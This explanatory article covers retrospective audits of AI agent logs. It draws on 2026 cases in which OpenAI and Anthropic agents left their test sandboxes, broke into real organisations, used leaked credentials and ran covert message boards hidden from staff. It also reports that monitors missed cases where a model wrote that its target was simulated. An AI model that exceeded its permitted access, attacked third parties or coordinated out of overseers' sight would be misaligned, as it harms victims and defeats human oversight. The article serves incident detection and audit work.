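# Retrospective Auditing of AI Agent Logs: Finding Incidents Nobody Noticed

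## What a retrospective audit is and what it looks for

A retrospective audit of AI agent logs is a search of stored records for incidents that nobody flagged or understood when they happened. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task on its own through actions such as running commands, opening web pages and sending files, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. An incident is an event in which an agent's unauthorised or harmful action had, or nearly had, real effects. Developers run so many agents that people read only a small part of the records, so an incident can go undetected in a company's own files for months.

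In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The tests were capture-the-flag evaluations, hacking exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") from a target machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

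### What the records contain

Fortune (2026) described an evaluation run as a single test session in which a model works on a task inside a controlled environment that logs its actions. This environment is usually a sandbox, which is isolated to keep the agent's actions away from the company's other systems and the internet. Some sandboxes have deliberate openings, for example because agents often need to install software. OpenAI gave its agents an internal package server for this purpose, which the agents later used to get out. A sandbox escape occurs when a model exploits a flaw to reach systems beyond the boundary. Anthropic's models did not need to exploit a flaw because a route out was already open.

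A transcript is the stored record of one agent run. It holds the instructions, the tool calls (the commands and requests the agent sends to other software), the outputs that came back and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers). The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep timestamps, identifiers, and the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding (the code that passes text between a model and its tools), because the fault behind an incident may lie in the scaffolding.

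Infrastructure logs come from the systems around the agent: the network, the identity service that checks passwords and keys, the storage, the host machine. The agent's own software does not write them. An invented run shows how the two kinds of record fit together. Here is the transcript, much shortened:

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Instruction | Retrieve the flag from the company server "orion". You have no internet access. |
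| 14:02:31 | Chain of thought | Nothing at the expected address. Perhaps orion has a second one. |
| 14:02:33 | Tool call | Look up the address of "orion" |
| 14:02:34 | Tool output | 203.0.113.40 |
| 14:03:10 | Chain of thought | There is no internet here, so this must be part of the exercise. Try a common password. |
| 14:03:12 | Tool call | Log in to 203.0.113.40 as "admin", password "admin"; list the database |
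| 14:03:15 | Tool output | Login accepted. Tables: customers, invoices |
| 14:04:02 | Final message | Flag not found. |

And these are the matching lines from the network log:

```
time      source    destination    port  action   bytes out  bytes in
14:02:33  10.0.4.9  198.51.100.53  53    allowed         62        94
14:03:12  10.0.4.9  203.0.113.40   443   allowed      1,840    48,212
```

Every machine in this sandbox has an address beginning with 10. The two destinations lie outside it, so the instruction was wrong about the internet and the agent has just logged in to a stranger's server. Someone reading only the transcript could easily accept the agent's explanation that the server belonged to the exercise. Someone reading only the network log would find that 48 kilobytes came back and have no idea what they were. The test's results sheet, meanwhile, would contain one more failed attempt.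 (The invention is not far-fetched: in one of Anthropic's incidents the made-up target company shared its name with a real web domain.)

### How an audit differs from other checks

A live monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after the July discovery. When a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

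A retrospective audit is most similar to offline monitoring, the routine review of transcripts after the actions are done, and the same software can do both. An offline monitor checks new records on a schedule against criteria chosen in advance, whereas an audit goes back over old records with a question that nobody was asking when the runs took place. Anthropic routinely reviewed transcripts before July, but for evaluations it generally reviewed only a sample.

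Pre-release testing examines what a model would do in situations that testers construct, while an audit examines what models actually did. The two overlapped in 2026 because the break-ins happened during pre-release tests, whose designers were measuring hacking skill and looking mainly at success rates. The AI Security Institute had warned in general terms that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release tests of behaviour had not indicated misbehaviour this severe either, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

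A retrospective audit starts without a known incident and may not find one. An investigation starts from a known incident and works back to its causes. Ezell and colleagues' framework, designed for investigations, sorts these causes into faults in the system, in its surroundings and in how the agent handled information. Investigators may also use resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in an old transcript, often with edited evidence, to see what it does. Either activity can lead to the other. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, prompted Anthropic's audit, and what that audit found then needed investigating. OpenAI's own investigation grew to include a retrospective review of millions of runs.

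### Four ways an incident goes unnoticed

Detection latency is the time between an event and its recognition by someone able to respond. Security practitioners use a related measure called dwell time. Four different failures can lengthen detection latency, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Perhaps nobody recorded the event. Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the AI developer by default stores none of their inputs and outputs. Or a transcript may exist without a matching network log. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in September to ask whether anyone had collected network logs from the affected test environments and whose job it was to read them, and complained that the company had not addressed the question before. Anthropic admitted that it and its testing partner could have reviewed "transcripts or network logs more thoroughly",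 which suggests that some logs existed. Deleting a record has much the same effect as never making one, because nobody can read a transcript after its retention period (how long a company keeps it) has run out.

Other incidents go unnoticed because nobody reads the existing records. Anthropic's incidents mostly fall into this category. The company had the transcripts throughout and found the incidents within two days of deciding to look.

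Other incidents are missed because a reviewer sees them but does not understand them. When OpenAI's staff dealt with a compromised internal server in early July, the incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages that agents had been leaving for one another on it. Automated monitors can fail in the same way. Anthropic ran a backtest, which means running a new monitor on the records of a known past incident to see whether it would have caught it. Its new offline monitors, which relied on the chain of thought, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor's verdict reflected that claim.

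Finally, someone may understand an event but not report it to anyone who can act. The nearest example is from late May, when an internal team at OpenAI observed agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. Casar's letter treats this as a failure to escalate. That may be right, but OpenAI's account covers what the team observed and not how the team interpreted it, so the team could equally have misunderstood what it saw.

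Where an auditor should look depends on why an incident went unnoticed. Searching transcripts will turn up incidents that nobody read about, and rereading them with a better question may turn up incidents that were misunderstood. An event that the developer never recorded could only be found in somebody else's records, such as the victim's. If a message about the incident led to no action, the evidence is in alert histories, support tickets and staff correspondence, which a search of agent transcripts does not cover.

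### What counts as an incident

Official definitions of an incident differ, which changes what an audit counts. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or imminently threatens to break a law or security policy. NIST's glossary page *Computer Security Incident* lists several competing definitions, including one that replaces "imminently" with "potentially" and so covers many more cases. The OECD definition, which Ezell and colleagues quote, is stricter because it requires actual harm to people, critical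 infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard.

Definitions of an incident disagree about harmless boundary violations. After July, Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside. Each of these could be an incident under the NIST guide, which requires only a breach of policy, but none is under the OECD's definition. A third test is whether the action had, or nearly had, real effects. By that test, finding a working route to the internet but not needing it is probably an incident, while reading a file in a neighbouring test folder is not. A sensible auditor records both kinds of violation and counts them separately.

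A retrospective audit should include failed attempts because they can reveal a problem before it does much harm. On May 8, one of OpenAI's agents was stuck on a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, so it tried to trick the internal package server into fetching outside material for it. The attempt failed, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded with the same general technique. The first attempt counts as a near miss because the agent tried to cross the boundary and only the server's response prevented it.

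A retrospective audit includes alerts that somebody has already closed, because some may have been closed by mistake. On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to an agent probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Closing the alert did not change what the agent had done, so the event stays within the audit's scope until somebody understands it. Anthropic has reported a similar problem with its training environments, some of which stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about them as false alarms.

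An incident does not have to involve crossing a sandbox boundary either. In a test by the AI Security Institute, a Claude model had internet access by design and still took a series of unauthorised actions online. A search only for sandbox leaks would miss such a case. The definition also does not depend on how the model interpreted its situation. A break-in at a real company is an incident even if the agent's chain of thought describes the company as fictional.

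### Recall, precision and base rate

Four terms describe how well a search performs, and they are easiest to learn from a table of invented counts. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 transcripts contain a real incident, and that an automatic filter flags 1,000 of the 100,000.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,998 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

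Recall is the share of real incidents that the search finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real incidents, here 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8%. The other 992 flagged records are false positives. The base rate is how often incidents occur in a stated population of runs, here 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The filter in this example wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless runs, but more than 99% of its flags are false because harmless runs far outnumber incidents. Precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of harmless runs that the filter wrongly flags and *b* is the base rate. If the base rate were a hundred times higher, at 1,000 incidents in 100,000 runs, the same filter would have a precision of about 45%.

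Auditors usually handle low precision with a two-stage scan, in which a quick filter checks every record and a closer review checks those it flagged. The closer review can remove most of the 992 false positives, but it cannot find the two incidents among the 99,000 unflagged records, because nobody reads those. A real auditor also does not have the whole table. Reading the flagged records reveals the 8 incidents and the 992 false positives, but not how many incidents the other 99,000 records contain, so the auditor cannot calculate recall.

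Real base rates can be far lower than one in 10,000, and they depend heavily on the choice of population. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, the total rose to four incidents of that severity spread over seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely, not because the models had become safer. The additional incident dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had left out of the first search by mistake, so even a perfect reading of all 141,006 runs would have missed it.

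## Detection latency: how long incidents go unseen

The incident that Anthropic's first search missed happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, so its detection latency was about seven months. Dividing that delay into three intervals helps show the company what to fix. Time to first signal runs from the event until some sign of it, such as an alert, an outage or a complaint, reaches a person. Time to recognition runs from that sign until somebody understands what happened. Time to escalation runs from then until someone with the authority to respond knows about it, and is zero if the person who worked it out has that authority.

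Suppose an agent breaks into a server on 1 March. An engineer sees odd traffic on 11 March and blames a faulty script. On 31 March a colleague rereads the log and realises that an agent caused it, and the security team hears about it on 2 April. The latency is 10 + 20 + 2 = 32 days, of which a more sensitive alarm could have cut at most the first 10.

Dwell time is how long an intruder spends inside a system before anyone detects the intrusion. For an intruder who stays until caught, dwell time and detection latency are almost the same. An agent in a test usually leaves much sooner because its run ends. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the January run stopped when the model used up its computing budget. After that, the victim had no new activity to notice, but the detection latency kept growing.

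### Dwell times in human intrusions

Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, publishes the best-known dwell times. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median of nine days for internal discovery and 25 for external discovery.

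Attackers announce themselves mostly in ransomware cases, because they must contact the victim to collect a ransom. In 44% of those cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker. An agent looking for the answer to a test has no such reason to contact anyone, so AI incidents are not discovered this way.

IBM reports much longer times. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes an annual study, with the Ponemon Institute, of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. The mean time was 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Part of the gap between Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183 comes from comparing a median with a mean. The samples also differ, since Mandiant counts attacks its own staff investigated and IBM relies on interviews with breached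 organisations.

Readers can learn almost nothing about the longest cases from a median. In an invented example, nine intrusions lasted 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 20, 40, 122 and 393 days before discovery, with a median of 14 days and a mean of about 68. If the longest had lasted ten years instead, the mean would rise to about 429 days and the median would still be 14. Mandiant's data have a long tail of this kind. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

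Undiscovered intrusions are a worse problem, because an intrusion enters the data only once somebody finds it. The delays that have not yet ended are therefore missing, and these are often the longest. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose that four more intrusions exist alongside the invented nine, each still undiscovered after more than 40 days. The true median for all thirteen is then at least 40 days, not 14. Nobody could make that correction from the nine known cases, because they give no information about how many others there are.

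Better searching can make detection look slower. Before its July review, Anthropic knew of none of its four incidents and so had no latency to report. By the end of August it knew of all four, the oldest from January. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) suggests that Mandiant's median rose from 11 to 14 days because attackers are getting better at evading defences. That may well be right, but defenders searching for old intrusions would also raise the median, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations.

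The longest delays in Mandiant's report involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor hidden on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. These intrusions went undetected for an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. With 90-day retention, an average victim had lost the records of roughly the first 300 days by the time it looked, including any trace of how the intruder got in. Investigators can then date the intrusion only from the oldest surviving evidence, so even the dwell times reported for discovered cases may be underestimates.

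### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI has published the most detailed chronology of any AI incident so far, and most of its entries predate the break-in at Hugging Face. The earliest is from 20 April 2026, when an agent wrote a file to the internal package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled an earlier chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. That chronology dated the first file to 8 May. After further investigation, OpenAI's technical report moved the date 18 days earlier, though 20 April is only the earliest write OpenAI could confirm on that server.

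On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on the package server asking for it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the server, so they did not have to break in.

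By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly using what they had learned on the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden access. On 26 May, in an unrelated workload, agents found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July break-in.

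A month later, agents working on ExploitGym took control of the package server itself. ExploitGym is an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June the agents used a flaw in the server to obtain administrator rights. The next day's alert concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. The on-call staff let the run continue after the alert. Responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. By 29 June agents were running their own commands on the server.

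The next sign came by accident late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down. The outage led to the internal investigation that uncovered the compromise, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). If the traffic had been lighter, the agents might have kept their access longer. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, brought up a rebuilt one early on 6 July and blocked the routes they knew about. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

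Agents were on the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came up. They started a new message board the same day, this time writing their messages as folder names. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, going from a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related requests pointed to a problem inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of a host machine. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one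 agent captured the flag it had been set to find.

OpenAI connected its agents' activity to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, largely through a routine request. Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server.

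### What each delay consisted of

The latency depends on which event starts the clock. This table counts the days to 20 July from each candidate.

| Starting point | Days to 20 July | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April: first file on the package server | 91 | The server kept a trace, but nobody is known to have looked at it |
| 12 May: first message to other agents | 69 | The same, for the first two weeks |
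| 26 May: internet access through the server; a team notices at about this time | 55 | People saw it but either misunderstood it or did not pass it on |
| 27 June: port-sweep alert | 23 | Responders investigated and let the run continue |
| 4 July: outage begins | 16 | Responders found the compromise but missed the importance of the messages |
| 11 July: intrusion at Hugging Face begins | 9 | No alert until 19 July; OpenAI did not connect the public disclosure with its agents |
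| 19 July: alert inside OpenAI | 1 | Responders needed a day to trace the link |

The latency of the Hugging Face break-in is nine days, counted from when the break-in began. The longer figures measure how much warning OpenAI had. The May observation came about 46 days before the intrusion, the port-sweep alert 14 days before, and the responders' discovery of the compromised server six days before. Holding OpenAI to the full 91 days would be harsh, because a stray file on a package server is weak evidence. The case for counting from 26 May is stronger, because by then people had noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules.

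Counting from the first message on 12 May, OpenAI went about 14 days without a signal and then another 55 before it made the link. Roughly four fifths of the 69 days passed after somebody had seen something. Reading more logs would have shortened the first two weeks. Shortening the rest of the delay would have required people to understand what they were looking at or tell the right colleague.

The events of 27 June suggest that escalation was part of the problem. If OpenAI's account is in chronological order, responders had connected the port sweep with the message board by then. Yet OpenAI also says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know the board existed. In that case, people inside the company knew about the board for at least eight days while those leaders did not. But OpenAI wrote its account afterwards, and may have described the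 June alert in terms that nobody used at the time.

The on-call staff's response is defensible because ExploitGym is designed to make models hack things. A port sweep from one of its runs looks like expected behaviour, and most such alerts are probably harmless. But this sweep was inside OpenAI's research network, and the use of a package server as a stepping stone is hard to explain as part of the exercise. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

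OpenAI has since set time limits for its monitoring of models' reasoning. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging a concern, and the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. The second limit would have mattered on 27 June, when the run continued. Neither limit shortens the time to first signal, which depends on whether a monitor covers the run and flags anything.

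### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay, by contrast, was almost entirely time in which nobody was looking for this kind of event. The company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unseen for between 85 and 114 days, depending on the exact date. The search took about one day, or around 1% of that time.

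Anthropic's first signal was a competitor's announcement about a different set of models. Nothing in its account suggests that it had misread an earlier warning, and the victims had not raised the alarm. Staff recognized the incidents quickly once they read the transcripts, and Anthropic suspended all its hacking evaluations on the day the review began. It told its testing partner and contacted the victims on Monday 27 July, three days after finding the incidents.

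In one of the three incidents, one of the models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's automated security removed it within about an hour. Removing the package didn't require identifying its source, and evidently nobody traced it back to Anthropic. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it read its own transcripts.

The January incident went unnoticed the longest, for between 182 and 242 days. Anthropic found the overlooked batch of transcripts in August while gathering records requested by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic had engaged to investigate the incidents. By then, Anthropic had already done its own search and published a count of three incidents, missing this fourth one.

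Anthropic names two measures that would have helped find the problem sooner: checking every route to the internet before an evaluation begins, and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time. The check would have caught the misconfiguration without anyone reading a transcript. It would probably have been the easier remedy in the January case too, where the basic cause was also an internet connection that was supposed to be closed.

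### Who found the 2026 cases

Victims, testers and outside researchers found some of the other cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also broke into the application of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Modal confirmed this in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (28 July 2026). According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first ran code in the customer's application on 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was not affected.

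OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months to DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers, and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove their posts, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026). The case became public only in September, with a Reuters report on the 4th. OpenAI acknowledged it as a "misalignment incident". Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective had pieced the case together. Days later, they identified more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages and shared data without permission, Fortune (2026) reported.

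The date OpenAI learned about the wiki is disputed. According to CPO Magazine, the researchers say OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site after the agents began posting there, while OpenAI says it is still reviewing the incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company kept quiet about the case for weeks. If so, some of the time before September was a delay in disclosure, not detection. The date an incident becomes public is a poor guide to detection latency when the company already knew about it.

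The UK AI Security Institute discovered Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised online actions during the institute's own testing and reported them on 4 August. Anthropic left this case out of its September assessment of the other four incidents and said it would assess the transcripts from this case separately.

The table below covers the cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Where the date of discovery is uncertain, it gives the date of the first public report.

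| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and how | Date found or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: package server compromised | From 26 June | Company, after an outage | Found 5 July |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Victim; OpenAI traced its own role after an alert | Reported 16 July; OpenAI's role found 20 July |
| OpenAI: Modal customer | From 9 July | Investigation of the Hugging Face case | Reported 28 July |
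| OpenAI: German wiki | Three months in 2026 | Outside researchers; the moderator had already been removing posts | Reported 4 September |
| OpenAI (apparently): more websites | Not established | The same researchers | Reported 9 September |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | April onwards | Company review of old transcripts | Found 24 July |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | Company review of an overlooked batch | Found in August |
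| AI Security Institute: Claude Mythos 5 | During the institute's own test | Tester | Reported 4 August |

The list has the same bias as Mandiant's dwell times, because it includes only cases that somebody found. Even so, it gives little reason to rely on victims to notice incidents. Hugging Face is a technology company, and the agents had run code on 41 of its production machines. The wiki's moderator was dealing with thousands of edits. The break-ins found in Anthropic's transcripts were smaller and used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Quiet break-ins at ordinary organisations are the most likely to appear only in the developer's own records.

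The Nightingale collective did not have those records. Its members searched public websites for traces that agents had left and found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. This method cannot detect intrusions into private databases, and the researchers could often say only that the agents seemed to be OpenAI's. OpenAI could confirm whether they were from its transcripts, if it still has them.

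## What is recorded and how long it is kept

A retrospective audit can examine only the records that still exist. Companies usually decide which events to log and when to delete the logs long before anyone suspects an incident.

### What each record can show

No single record covers everything an agent does. The table pairs each common kind with an incident that the other kinds would probably miss.

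| Record | What it holds | Incident that it alone might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool calls in the transcript | What the agent was asked to do and the commands it issued | An agent with valid permissions deletes files that its instructions had put off limits |
| Chain of thought | The reasons the model wrote down | An agent recognises that its target is real and attacks anyway |
| Tool outputs | What came back from each command | A routine database query returns a stranger's customer records |
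| Subagent logs | The work of helper agents to which the main agent hands parts of a task | A helper takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of its report to the main agent |
| Network flow log | Address, port, time and volume of each connection | A program the agent started keeps sending data after the transcript ends |
| Identity and cloud control logs | Logins, keys used, changes to accounts, permissions and machines | Someone uses a key that an agent copied, on a machine where it does not belong |
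| Package or storage server log | Files written, read and deleted | Agents leave messages for one another in shared files |

The message board on OpenAI's package server is a real example of the last row. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the case at OpenAI's offices. A single transcript might show only one agent reading and writing a few files. The scale of the exchange is obvious only to someone who checks the server or compares many transcripts.

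The chain of thought mattered most in one of Anthropic's cases, in which an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. An offline monitor that Anthropic later ran over the transcript flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it there. None of the tool calls or outputs triggered a flag, perhaps because the damage is hard to see in them. If Anthropic had discarded the chain of thought, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in.

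Infrastructure logs are harder to interpret than transcripts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, discusses a "semantic gap" between what a machine logs and what an investigator wants to know. For example, a log may record that the agent clicked on a certain region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve".

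### What investigators need

Researchers were asking for agent logs well before the 2026 incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed keeping records of certain inputs and outputs, partly so that investigators could trace an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. A year later, Ezell and colleagues asked developers to record complete inputs and outputs, as well as the state of each tool before, during and after use. For an agent that shops online, that state would include the contents of the cart.

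They also want developers to keep change logs for each version of a system and to be able to give investigators the model and software that were running at the time. Resampling requires that model and software. A company that keeps a transcript but deletes the model can still read what happened, but it can't restart the run to test why it happened.

Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks against agents, and their list is even longer. It includes every read and write to an agent's memory (the notes it keeps between sessions), the identity behind each tool call, the messages between agents, and who delegated each task to whom. Memory is important because an attacker can plant instructions there gradually. A log of the final session would then contain the harmful action but not its origin. They say it is an open question how far back the logs must go to identify such an incident.

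These records are much more useful if an investigator can match them. In the invented run in the first section, the suspicious login appears in both logs at 14:03:12, so the match is easy. With a thousand agents working at once, an investigator could blame the wrong run if the logs' clocks differ by a few seconds and the logs don't share an identifier.

### Legal minimum periods

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules specifically for AI, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use them. Each organisation must keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, particularly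 on data protection, can override the six-month minimum.

The Act specifies little of what the logs must contain. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that no article requires fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that six months of logs may not be enough to recognise an attack that builds up slowly.

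These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the six-month minimum. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. Stand-alone systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

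As of December 2026, the six-month rule does not yet apply to anyone. When it does, it probably won't cover a developer's internal hacking tests, because it applies only to systems used in high-risk fields.

US federal agencies had a much stricter rule until 22 May 2026, when the White House budget office (OMB) rescinded Memorandum M-21-31. The 2021 memorandum required 12 months of active storage and another 18 months of cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to read. GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* traces the rule to the SolarWinds intrusions, after which the government found that it lacked the logs to reconstruct what the attackers had done. The replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, which cuts the total from 30 months to 12.

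OMB argues that storing vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst fears harmful results. The new minimum is also weaker than it appears, because an agency can reach Level 3, the highest level with a deadline on the memo's maturity scale, with just three months of searchable logs. The memo's guidance on log content is more useful for AI incidents, because it lists what investigators must be able to work out from the logs, including which identity performed an operation, which addresses it connected to and how much data an incident affected.

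The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has a similar split. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, requires companies that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis.

Neither the federal memo nor the card standard was written for an AI developer's test environments. In practice, the companies could choose whether to keep the transcripts of the 2026 break-ins.

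### What AI companies keep

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered zero-retention contracts to approved customers. But "zero-retention" and "no-logging" terms can have exceptions. *Visibility into AI Agents* noted that Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its no-logging provision.

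Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check the traffic of customers with zero retention, but the company cannot go back to that traffic months later to investigate a new question.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days, then deleting them unless its automated systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. For customers using the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

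Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing away from the retention requirement by September, after businesses objected that it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. "Drops" overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page that includes models from November 2026, still has 30 days as the default. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications, but only for a limited time, and the exception does not mention the Mythos models.

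Anthropic planned to introduce the longer-term replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. It combines automated safety monitoring with the option for customers to store the monitoring data on cloud systems they control. If a customer chose this option, the records would still exist, but Anthropic would probably need the customer's cooperation to search them for something new.

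Companies disclose far less about their internal runs. Anthropic's accounts of its 2026 searches give no retention period for evaluations, training runs or staff use of agents. The January transcripts still existed in August, so Anthropic had kept at least some internal records for about seven months. OpenAI's investigators could still confirm a file write from 20 April, but that evidence covers only one server and doesn't establish the company's policy.

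### What three retention periods would have preserved

The table shows how far back each company's internal records would have gone if it had deleted every record after a fixed period. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, so a 30-day period would have left it with records from 23 June onwards, a six-month period with records from 23 January, and a 12-month period with records from 23 July 2025. For OpenAI, the table counts back from 20 July, the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

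| Event | Age on that day | 30 days | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: January break-in | 173–203 days | Deleted | Kept only if it happened on or after 23 January | Kept |
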